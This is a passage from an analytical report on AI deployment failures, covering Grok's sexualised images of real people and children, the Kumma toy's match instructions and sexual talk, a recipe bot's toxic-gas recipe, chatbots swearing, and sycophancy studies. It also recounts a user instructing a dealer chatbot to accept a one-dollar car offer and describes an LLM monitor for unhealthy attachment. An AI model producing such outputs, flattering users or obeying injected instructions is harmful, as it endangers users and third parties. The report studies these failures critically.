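The definition of "sexualised" matters more than either kind of error. It included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as people in sexual positions. The researchers didn't see the requests or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell which images showed real people, which people had consented, or which originals were already sexualised. Some requests came from adult content creators editing their own pictures to attract attention, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Three million is therefore not an estimate of how many times Grok undressed someone against their will, and nobody has published a good estimate of that number.

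The Center's study doesn't support Vergnolle's claim, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The figure is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and some of the images it covers may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

Whatever the exact number, these failures were not rare. If one in 200 of Grok's images was a sexualised image of a child, a tester who looked at 500 of its public image posts would have had a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Finding the problem did not require tests designed to detect one-in-a-million outputs. But making the failure much rarer would not have been enough to solve it. If Grok had produced such images a thousand times less often, it would still have produced about 23 in eleven days.

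The first restriction on who could use Grok's image tool came much sooner than Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. But Grok still posted 4.6 million images before the restriction took effect, so the correction was slow relative to the tool's output.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

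By 3 December 2026, the European Commission had not reached a decision in its investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. In one report, X acknowledged that people who share child sexual abuse material work hard to evade controls, but still classed the material's spread on the platform as a "low risk item".

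X may have written those reports before it introduced one-click editing. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok anyway, because the chatbot is either part of X's service or closely related to it. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

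Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia accuses the companies of leaving out safeguards that most other developers use, and of misleading the public in January about the new limits. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. It also alleges that Grok's standing instructions directed it to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" or "girl" necessarily meant a person was underage. The company had published these instructions, so a court can check this claim more easily than most claims about private chats.

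Assuming good intent is reasonable for most requests. Most people who ask a chatbot about teenagers, for example, are parents, teachers or teenagers. But it is a bad policy when someone asks for a person in a photograph to be undressed. Some users may be editing pictures of themselves, but the model can't verify this.

New Mexico sued on 1 December and named Musk personally. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the companies ignored warnings from staff. No court has yet tested any of the three states' allegations.

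The company told the Associated Press that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent, and that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Masnick and Bode at Techdirt report that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make abuse imagery, in some cases after X reported them. In July xAI sued a user over such imagery, while people depicted in Grok's images were suing xAI. In its IPO filing, SpaceX put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million.

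### Harm to people who never used the product

Grok produced the images its users asked for, and these hurt the people in the photographs, whereas the dangerous replies in the companion cases usually hurt the person who received them. On 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn’t give you my permission" under a picture of herself.

This can be harmful even if nobody is fooled. Grok posted the pictures from its own account in reply to public requests, so most people who saw them there knew they were fake, but the woman was still on display in a way she had not agreed to. A fake that people believe can do further damage, for example if an employer sees it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* concerns British under-18s who report sexual images of themselves and say that someone faked or manipulated them. They want the images removed whether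 or not their classmates think the images are real.

User ratings are also a poor measure of this harm. An illustrator discards bad pictures, but someone who wants to humiliate a classmate keeps the most humiliating one and may rate the tool highly for it. A developer that relies on user satisfaction will count this as a success, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal rewarded flattery. Even a perfect survey of users would leave out people like the classmate, who are harmed by the tool without using it.

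Restricting access to an image generator protects children less than restricting access to a companion chatbot. Character.AI can protect a child from its characters by keeping the child out of open-ended chat, but if X keeps the same child away from Grok, an adult can still upload the child's school photograph. A paywall does tie each request to a payment card, which may deter some people and help the police find others. But Virginia argues in its complaint that the paywall simply made the images profitable.

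Cause and effect are easier to establish than in the companion lawsuits, because the image is itself the harm and there is no doubt which system made it. It is harder to know whether the user would have made it with another tool. Indicator notes that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots have also produced non-consensual sexual images, and specialised "nudify" apps reach millions of people.

Some of Grok's users would surely have gone elsewhere, but most probably would not have. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted about 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison with Grok's images is rough, because making a video took more effort than typing a sentence under a post. Still, Grok's output rose fourteenfold within days of a new button and a joke by Musk, which suggests that many people made these images because it was easy and looked acceptable.

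The company's point about bad actors is partly right. A person who asks for a sexual image of a child has done something terrible, unlike a lonely person who confides in a chatbot. Makers of cameras and photo editors are not usually held responsible for how customers use them. But Grok, unlike a photo editor, made the picture itself and then published it from its own account. Its maker could also have it refuse such requests, which isn't possible with a camera.

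Removing an image after it has been posted undoes only part of the harm, because anyone who saved a copy can post it again. On 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

### Text fiction and artistic freedom

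Unlike Grok's pictures, AI Dungeon's stories were usually about invented characters, and only the player read them until moderators began reading them too. An unpublished story about an imaginary child has no victim in the way that an altered photograph does. But a sexual story about a named classmate has a victim once someone shares it, so the medium explains only part of the difference.

Latitude defended both its filter and its game by saying it still stood for "freedom of thought and expression" and had zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors. The case for artistic freedom is serious, because fiction has always dealt with murder, cruelty and abuse, and some people write about abuse because they survived it. When a few companies supply the models behind most AI writing tools, one company's caution, like OpenAI's about fantasy violence, can limit what many people can write with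 those tools.

However, a company that refuses to generate a story doesn't stop anyone from writing it. A game also differs from a word processor because the model generates half the text and may steer the story toward content that players, some of them children, didn't intend. The dispute over AI Dungeon produced no evidence on whether private fiction of this kind makes anyone more likely to abuse a child. Latitude could reasonably ban such content without that evidence, because an accurate filter would have little effect on other writers.

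The argument is much weaker for Grok's pictures of real people. Its best example is satire, since politicians have to put up with rude drawings and the deputy prime minister of Sweden was among the people Grok put in a bikini. But a satirist can still use cartoons, words and every other kind of picture without realistic sexualised photographs. Adults who edited their own photographs for creative work have a better complaint, because a blanket refusal takes away something that harmed nobody. They can use other software, though, while a stranger whose photograph Grok wrongly alters has no similar remedy.

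Realistic pictures of people who don't exist are an intermediate case. If they show adults, no real person's consent is violated, but if they appear to show children, they could still lead investigators to search for a victim who doesn't exist or make a real one harder to find among the fakes. Laws on intimate images and abuse material differ in how they treat these cases.

Latitude's current policy, *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?*, bans content that "promotes or glorifies" the sexual exploitation of children. That wording leaves room for a novel in which abuse is a crime with consequences. But the difference between depicting abuse and glorifying it may only become clear over many pages, and a filter that checks replies one at a time could easily miss it.

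## A talking toy, a recipe generator and a game character: novelty products with harmful and harmless failures

In 2025 a talking teddy bear told testers where to look for knives, and a Darth Vader character in a video game swore while chatting to players. Both products were meant to amuse people, and both used a language model to generate speech. The swearing was unlikely to hurt anyone, but some of what the bear said could have led a child to start a fire.

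### FoloToy's Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker inside, made by FoloToy, a Singapore company. A child holds down a button in its paw to talk, and a language model writes the reply. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, part of a yearly series on dangerous toys that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published since the 1980s. They bought four toys with built-in chatbots, but one could not stay connected to the internet. The other two that worked were Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, and Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio that is unrelated to xAI's chatbot.

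The researchers asked each toy where to find dangerous objects and what it knew about sex, drugs and violence. They asked some questions at the start of a conversation and again during longer ones, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour. The team consulted developmental psychologists about the method, but only adults talked to the toys.

With its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumma suggested where a family might keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the user to ask an adult. When the researchers selected a model from the French company Mistral on FoloToy's website, the toy explained step by step how to light a match and added that matches are for grown-ups.

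Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to deflect questions about sex and drugs, although Kumma usually gave a little information before changing the subject. In longer conversations, Kumma's safeguards failed. One researcher talked to it about the cartoon Peppa Pig, then about ideas for a date, and then mentioned a single sexual term. Kumma explained the term, listed varieties of it and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions it gave explicit advice and brought up sexual role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children.

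By that point the researcher had raised several sexual topics and pressed the bear about them. Murray and colleagues think a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. But because Kumma kept adding ideas the researcher hadn't raised, a child who had only overheard a word could have learnt much more than they asked about.

OpenAI had acknowledged three months earlier that its safeguards weaken in long exchanges. The other two toys avoided the problem in different ways. Miko 3 mostly treated each remark as the start of a new conversation. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, it gave no answer. This made the toy dull, but it also meant nobody could gradually steer it into inappropriate content. Curio's rocket could follow a longer conversation and, in this small test, still kept to its limits. It would talk about the glory of dying in battle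 in Norse mythology, but it refused to let a researcher carry a weapon in the game they were playing.

The toys gave different answers to the same question on different occasions, and Murray and colleagues describe what they published as only a sample. Their results therefore can't show how often children would hear such replies. Some unsuitable replies came without the user asking about an unsuitable subject. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and chatted about the game with its user's age set to five.

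### How much harm Kumma could have done

Kumma's advice on where to find knives was of little use to a child, because the toy couldn't see the kitchen and a five-year-old probably knows which drawer they are in. But a child might take a helpful answer as permission. The instructions for lighting matches were worse because they teach a skill, and a fire can kill people other than the child. Sexual talk can upset or confuse a child even if the child does nothing in response, but nobody knows how much damage one such conversation does.

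Parents would have found it hard to notice any of this, because FoloToy gave them no record of what the toy and their child said. They would have learned of a bad conversation only if they were in the room or the child mentioned it. Curio, by contrast, gives parents a full transcript of their child's conversations with its rocket.

Murray and colleagues describe no child harmed by Kumma. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless classes the case as "direct harm" to children's health and safety and attributes the match instructions to GPT-4o. Both claims are wrong, or at least go beyond the evidence, because adults held the conversations and Mistral's model gave the match instructions.

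The same PIRG report also covers high-powered magnets, which can pinch the gut together if a child swallows two of them. These magnets sent 26,600 people to American emergency rooms between 2010 and 2021 and killed at least seven. AI toys have no such record, but they are very new, and hospital figures would miss most of the harms that worry psychologists, such as a child preferring a toy that never disagrees to friends who do.

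### Withdrawal, return and the 2026 tests

FoloToy suspended sales of all its toys after the report came out and promised a safety audit. OpenAI cut the company off for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Before publication, OpenAI had told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models and that developers must keep minors safe. It also said it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors use of its services. PIRG asked why, in that case, OpenAI let toy companies use its models at all, which is a good question because a rule against child users does little to protect children if developers put the models in toys.

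Kumma was back on sale before the end of November, and FoloToy said it had strengthened the bear's protections, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale following its brief foray*. It is less clear which AI model or chatbot the bear then used. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's web portal and concluded that OpenAI's suspension appeared to be over. Gizmodo noted that the company's website still advertised GPT-4o. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, according to the website, the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

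All three may have been right when they looked. But to judge whether the bear was safe, a buyer would have needed to know which model it used. If customers can switch models, testing only the default can miss failures in the others.

The audit lasted two weeks at most, which could have been long enough. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 long conversations, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a company needs about 3,000 long conversations without a failure. One person talking to one bear for an hour at a time would need more than four months, day and night. Software that simulates a child could hold the same conversations in text, many at once, within a day or two, but the quality of the test would depend on how well the software imitated a child.

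A year later the bear did much better. In PIRG's tests of seven toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A small company could therefore largely fix the failure that made Kumma notorious, or at least reduce it until a handful of testers no longer ran into it.

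Other toys failed much as Kumma had. A $120 panda from GoLabs gave the researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives. A plastic bunny that Alilo markets for children as young as three gave explicit sexual advice. Both toys' filters grew less reliable as conversations continued. The bunny had also failed PIRG's tests in 2025, after which Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review. PIRG considered whatever fix followed insufficient.

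Common Sense Media, which also produced the assessment of Character.AI that Kentucky relies on, tested the toys Miko 3, Grem and Bondu. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable". More than a quarter of the toys' replies were unsuitable for children, according to Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*. That figure probably overstates what a typical child would hear, because the testers presumably asked more awkward questions than most children do. The rating also covers privacy and emotional attachment, and a lonely child can become too attached even to a toy that refuses every question about knives. This helps to explain why the rating was so poor even though, as Miko can point out, PIRG praised the consistency of Miko's safeguards in 2026.

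On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys to children. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's American site, and many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon then removed toys from at least eight brands, including the panda, the bunny, and toys from Miko and Curio, which had done comparatively well in PIRG's first tests.

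California and New York have gone further and banned certain AI companion toys. California's ban covers the manufacture and sale of toys for children under 16 and lasts four years from 1 January 2027. New York's covers toys for children aged 12 and under and lasts five years from 22 February 2027.

### The supermarket's meal planner

The New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched a recipe generator, the Savey Meal-bot, in June 2023 to help shoppers use up leftovers. Customers typed in at least three ingredients, and a language model from OpenAI turned them into a recipe (Pekic, *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste*). The deployment seemed clearly low-stakes, because a bad recipe wastes some old vegetables and the cook can usually see that it is bad before starting.

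By August, customers were entering items that weren't food. The bot suggested "poison bread sandwiches", mosquito-repellent roast potatoes and a drink or dish that would have given off a toxic gas. The gas was chlorine according to Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine*, but chloramine according to Newshub (2023). The sandwich recipe recommended a glass of water to "dilute the toxic flavours". The model had evidently identified the ingredients as poisonous, but it still wrote the recipe and included the poison in the description.

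The text box made these outputs reachable. A language model will accept any word a customer types, and this one had the job of combining whatever it received into something to eat. Pak'nSave could instead have offered a menu of, for example, 500 foods. Choosing three of them gives

500 × 499 × 498 / 6 = 20,708,500

combinations, far too many for anyone to cook or even read. But to keep cleaning products out, somebody would only have had to check the 500 items on the list. With a text box there is no list to check, and the company must rely on the model or a filter to recognise every dangerous product under every brand name and misspelling.

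A menu would have made the tool less useful, because it was meant to use up whatever people had at home, including things its designers hadn't thought of. It also wouldn't have prevented more ordinary mistakes, such as undercooking chicken or dried kidney beans, which can make people ill. A cook is much more likely to follow a recipe with that kind of mistake than a recipe for poison gas. Although the strange outputs got the headlines, a good test of the planner would have focused mostly on cooking temperatures.

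No injury from the planner is on record. The people who shared the recipes had typed in household chemicals to see what would happen, and they knew not to make the result. The danger would have been real only for someone who mistook a cleaning product for an ingredient, as a young child or a confused adult might, and trusted the bot enough to follow its instructions. That combination is rare but possible, and Wongbandue's death shows that a chatbot's users can include someone who believes what almost everyone else would dismiss.

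The planner also had few users. A spokesperson promised to fine-tune its controls, and it stayed online until March 2025. By then it had received 144,000 visits and created about 88,300 unique recipes, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). If one recipe in 10,000 had been dangerous and had gone to somebody who wasn't joking, there would have been

88,300 × 0.0001 ≈ 9

such recipes over the tool's whole life. If one recipient in 100 had then followed the instructions, the expected number of people in danger would have been about 0.09. Both rates are guesses. With the same rates, a planner that wrote a million recipes a day would put one person in danger every day.

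### Three failures that stayed small

Epic Games added an AI version of Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite on 16 May 2025. Players could recruit him to their team and talk to him aloud. Google's Gemini model generated his replies, and a voice generator produced them in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with his family's agreement. Players soon got him to swear. In one widely shared clip, he repeated a streamer's swear word while disapproving of it. Epic said it had fixed the problem within 30 minutes.

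The fix was quick partly because swearing is easy to detect. A filter can catch most of it with a short list of words, without analyzing the conversation. Latitude had a much harder task with AI Dungeon, where an innocent number could look like a child's age. A word list also wouldn't catch an AI companion's reassuring answer to a man planning a murder.

Many of Fortnite's millions of players are children, but if 10,000 of them had heard Vader swear during that half hour, they would have heard the same language that other players shout at them over voice chat. A labour dispute lasted longer. Three days after the launch, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint against Epic, objecting that the company had replaced human performers' work without bargaining over it.

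A chatbot embarrassed the parcel company DPD in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a customer in London, was looking for a missing parcel and couldn't get useful information from the chatbot. He amused himself by asking it for a poem about a useless chatbot and encouraging it to swear, and it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat.

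Beauchamp originally complained that the chatbot couldn't help him find his parcel. Failures of that kind probably wasted more of DPD customers' time in total than the swearing did, as one would expect of a deployment that really is low-stakes.

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer removed the chatbot, and Bakke did not get the car.

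### What limited the damage

| Product | Worst reported output | Who received it | What serious harm would still have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Match instructions and explicit sexual talk | Adult testers | A child copying the instructions, or simply hearing the sexual talk |
| Meal planner | A recipe that produces a toxic gas | Customers who had typed in chemicals | Somebody following the recipe |
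| Darth Vader | Swearing | Players, some of them children | Hard to imagine |
| DPD's chatbot | Swearing and insults to DPD | A customer who had asked for them | Hard to imagine |
| Dealer's chatbot | A car for one dollar | A customer who was joking | Somebody at the dealership honouring the sale, or a court enforcing it |

The last three products had narrow jobs, but their makers had not confined the chatbots to a subject. DPD's, for example, wrote poetry on request. Customers still came for narrow purposes. They went to DPD about parcels and to the dealer about cars, and had little reason to stay for hours or confide in either bot. Kumma introduces itself as "your best AI friend", which invites longer and more personal conversations.

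The chatbots also had little power. The dealer's bot could write that the sale was agreed, but it couldn't sign the papers or hand over the keys, so dealership staff had plenty of chances to stop the sale. If the same model had been able to process orders and payments, the joke could have become an expensive mistake, though money could still have repaired the harm.

Bakke knew that the offer was absurd, and he would have struggled to persuade a court otherwise. But a company can be held liable for a more plausible error. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. He had no reason to doubt it. The absurd offer was therefore in some ways safer than the plausible error, as long as its reader was a sceptical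 adult. Young children can't be relied on to be sceptical, particularly when their teddy bear is talking to them.

Money can compensate the airline passenger, and an apology is more than enough for a rude poem, but neither can undo a burn or a poisoning. Reversibility matters more than any other feature because, if a harm can be undone, it matters less how many people believed the output or how long the company took to notice it.

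All three companies also learned of the failures quickly, because users found the outputs funny and published them. The meal planner's failures came to light the same way. Such posts alert companies to funny failures effectively and at little cost, but a four-year-old who is frightened or fascinated by what a toy says won't post about it. Kumma's failures became public only because a consumer group looked for them.

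None of this shows that the three deployments were low-stakes in the strict sense, because the chatbots may have been capable of worse replies than the ones people posted. The car dealer's chatbot probably comes closest, since few people in despair would confide in it. Darth Vader is harder to judge, because a child playing Fortnite could tell the character about being bullied or wanting to die. Epic quickly stopped the character from swearing, but that doesn't show how it would have replied to such a child.

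## What the cases have in common and where they differ

DPD and Character.AI both gave the public a chatbot for a purpose that seemed harmless. DPD's chatbot wrote a rude poem about the company, while a family blames Character.AI's characters for a boy's death. The table compares these products with the others.

| Product | Sold as | Used as | Worst output | Who was or could have been harmed | Reversible? | Time to detection | Strength of evidence |
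|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Entertainment | Friend, partner, therapist | Alleged encouragement of suicide | Users, including children | No | Months | Allegations, many of them settled |
| Replika (Chail) | Caring companion | Confidant for a planned killing | Reassurance about the plan | The Queen and Chail | A killing, no | Three weeks, at his arrest | Chats quoted by a judge, who did not decide their effect |
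| Big sis Billie | Supportive older sister | Flirtation | Invitation to a real address | A frail man, who died after a fall | No | Still happening four months after his death | Strong on the chat, weaker on its share in the death |
| ChatGPT | General assistant | Confidant, among much else | Practical help with suicide, by press and family accounts | Users in distress | No | Flattery: a day or so. Crises: months | Strong on flattery, untested in court on deaths |
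| AI Dungeon | Text adventure | Adventures and sexual stories | Sexual text involving minors | Players, and real people if a story named them | Usually, if nobody shares the story | Up to 16 months | Good on the output, poor on its frequency |
| Grok | Image tool | Undressing people in photographs | Sexualised images of children | People who had never used it | Only partly | Days | Strong: two separate counts |
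| Kumma | Children's toy | Unknown, apart from adults' tests | Match instructions, explicit sexual talk | Children (no known injury) | A burn, no | Unknown | Strong on the output |
| Meal planner | Recipes for leftovers | Recipes and jokes | Recipe for a toxic gas | A trusting cook (no known injury) | A poisoning, no | About two months | Strong on the output |
| Darth Vader, DPD, car dealer | Game character, customer service | Mostly as sold, plus teasing | Swearing, a car for one dollar | Hardly anyone | Yes | Soon, because users posted the outputs | Strong |

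The "sold as" column is a poor guide to the other columns. Only the meal planner could have poisoned someone, though it sounds safer than the Darth Vader character. The evidence also tends to be weaker where the alleged harm is worse. For example, two teams counted Grok's images, but nobody can count how many deaths a chatbot contributed to.

### Sold for one task, used for another

Character.AI called its product entertainment. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it. When describing their relationship with their chatbot in their own words, 51 per cent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner", although only 11.8 per cent chose companionship when asked their main reason for using the product. Among people who had come mainly for entertainment, about the same share used such terms.

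Some participants also shared their chats, which comprised 4,664 sessions. Users sought emotional or social support in 80 per cent of these sessions and engaged in romantic or intimate role-play in 68 per cent. About 31 per cent included role-play of risky or taboo scenes. These figures probably overstate how attached people were, because language models classified the sessions and a love scene can be just a story. Even so, a safety test that covered only jokes and adventures would have missed much of what adults did on the site.

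### When the people most at risk use a product most

Suppose 1 per cent of a product's users are vulnerable, but they account for 10 per cent of its conversations. If a safety team picks users at random and reads one conversation from each, only about 1 per cent of the conversations it reads will involve a vulnerable person, so the sample will understate vulnerable people's share of actual use tenfold.

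Now suppose that a bad reply is equally likely in any conversation, and that it seriously harms one in 100 vulnerable people who receive it but only one in 100,000 others. Weighting by users, the expected harm per bad reply is

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00011,

but weighting by conversations, it is

0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101,

which is about nine times as high. In general, the average of exposure times susceptibility equals the product of their two averages plus their covariance, a measure of how far they rise together. In this example the covariance accounts for 89 per cent of the harm, and a team that measured average use and average susceptibility separately would miss it.

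Replika shows that a companion chatbot can attract vulnerable people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that about 90 per cent of the students in the Replika survey by Maples and colleagues were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. This figure does not show whether vulnerable people also use chatbots more once they have started.

The most direct measurement comes from Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They gave Americans aged 18 to 25 a questionnaire that screens for early signs of psychosis. People with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried AI chatbots. They made up 28 per cent of those who had, but 47 per cent of those who used chatbots several times a day (53 out of 113). A high score is not a diagnosis,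 and high scorers were not significantly more likely to have long sessions.

The link with depression is weaker. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people. Among those who used AI daily, 32 per cent had at least moderate depression, compared with 26 per cent of the rest.

In these two surveys, vulnerable people's share of frequent users was about 1.6 and 1.2 times their share of the whole group, well below the tenfold gap in the invented example. But the surveys may understate the gap for the people most at risk. "Several times a day" covers both someone who asks for three recipes and someone who chats all night. And when a group includes more than a quarter of young users, its figures can't show how much the few in acute crisis use a chatbot.

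The kind of use may matter more than the amount. *Beyond Frequency* found no link between how often Chinese university students used AI and their depressive symptoms, but it found a slight link for those who used it for chat or companionship. In the Character.AI survey, heavier use was associated with higher well-being overall, but companionship use was associated with lower well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on did not use the site more intensively, but they told its chatbots more about themselves. Phang and colleagues found that lonelier participants in OpenAI's trial with MIT also had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT. A company that wants to know its exposure should count the conversations in which people confide, as well as total hours.

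Most of these studies can't show whether distress leads to chatbot use or the reverse. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use, and finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. The direction matters a great deal in a lawsuit, but not for the calculation above, because vulnerable people would have a larger share of the conversations either way.

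Very lonely people may also get a larger share of the benefits of AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among them. Shutting them out could therefore also do harm.

### A push towards agreement

To play a character, a model has to accept much of what the user says about the scene. If developers also train it on users' approval, they further encourage it to agree. Chail's Replika companion accepted that he was an assassin and told him he could go earlier than planned, as a character in a spy story might.

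*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. They usually responded better to suicidal thoughts, though in a few cases a chatbot encouraged self-harm. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship.

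The study didn't compare these chats with ordinary ones, where the 80 per cent figure could be just as high. The participants, many of whom came through a support group, volunteered because they had been harmed. Their logs are good evidence that chatbots kept agreeing with deluded people, but they can't be used to estimate how often agreement makes people deluded.

### No check between the output and the harm

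Grok posted altered photographs publicly from its own account without needing anyone's approval. The car dealer's chatbot agreed to an absurd sale, but staff would have had to hand over the car. A human check like this can make a very unreliable model tolerable.

An ordinary mistake by an AI system can become dangerous when nobody has to confirm its output before people act on it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student because the procedure didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before an armed response.

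With a companion chatbot, the harm may happen inside the user's head, so any check has to come before the reply appears. Staff can't read every private chat, but another model could. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) tested a model that judged 30 invented dialogues five times after each message. When all five verdicts had to agree, the check stopped all ten dialogues that showed an unhealthy attachment and none of the other 20. When a majority was enough, it also stopped six of the ten dialogues that were merely sycophantic.

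Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The dialogues were probably also easier than real ones, because Claude both wrote and judged them. The method processes about ten times as much text as a normal chatbot, which would be a serious expense for a company that already loses money on every month of chat.

### One model for everyone

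In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users, and the fault reached people all over the world within two days. A bad human adviser can mislead only a limited number of clients, and other advisers will usually make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

Suppose a million people use companion chatbots, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that harms one user in 100. If 1,000 separate models serve 1,000 people each, about ten models will be faulty and about 100 people will be harmed. If one model serves everybody, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody is harmed and a 1 per cent chance that 10,000 people are. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but the shared model concentrates the harm in a rare disaster. A good record so far is also weaker evidence of safety when everybody uses the same model,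 because it covers one model instead of 1,000.

Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture and have studied it mainly in decisions such as hiring and lending. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because they all make the same errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers three objections to monoculture. It accepts that variety has an informational advantage when the shared algorithm is only as good as each of the alternatives, but questions whether monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. It also finds that considerations of agency count both for and against monoculture. A shared chatbot may well be better than 1,000 cheap ones, and its maker can repair it for everybody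 at once, as OpenAI did with a rollback that took about a day.

### Damage per output and delay before correction

A deployment is low-stakes only if ρ × k is small, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before a correction. If each conversation, recipe or image counts as one decision, the cases fail this test in different ways.

If the families' accounts are right, both quantities were too large for Character.AI. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports the lawsuit's claim that Setzer began using the app around April 2023. He died ten months later, and the company took another 21 months to end open-ended chat for minors. Both quantities were also too large for Grok, which posted 4.6 million images before the first restriction. For Big sis Billie, k had no upper limit because Meta's rules allowed the replies,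 so nobody had a reason to correct them.

The meal planner carried high tail risk only because of the damage one output could do. It created only about 88,300 recipes in total, so k was small, but a single recipe for a toxic gas could kill. Replika also belongs in this group, although nobody outside its developer, Luka, knows its k. Even if Luka had retrained the model every night, one conversation could still have encouraged a killing.

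Among typical users, ChatGPT's flattery added up to serious harm only because it took three days to fix. Being told that a soggy cereal café has potential does very little harm, but if the flattery wasted one minute in each of 200 million conversations over those three days, users lost about 380 years in total. For a user with delusions, a single conversation could also do a lot of damage.

Darth Vader's swearing meets both criteria, since it did little harm and Epic stopped it within half an hour. AI Dungeon is harder to classify because, although the delay was long, people disagree about how much damage a private story about an imaginary child does.

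### Random, encouraged and permitted failures

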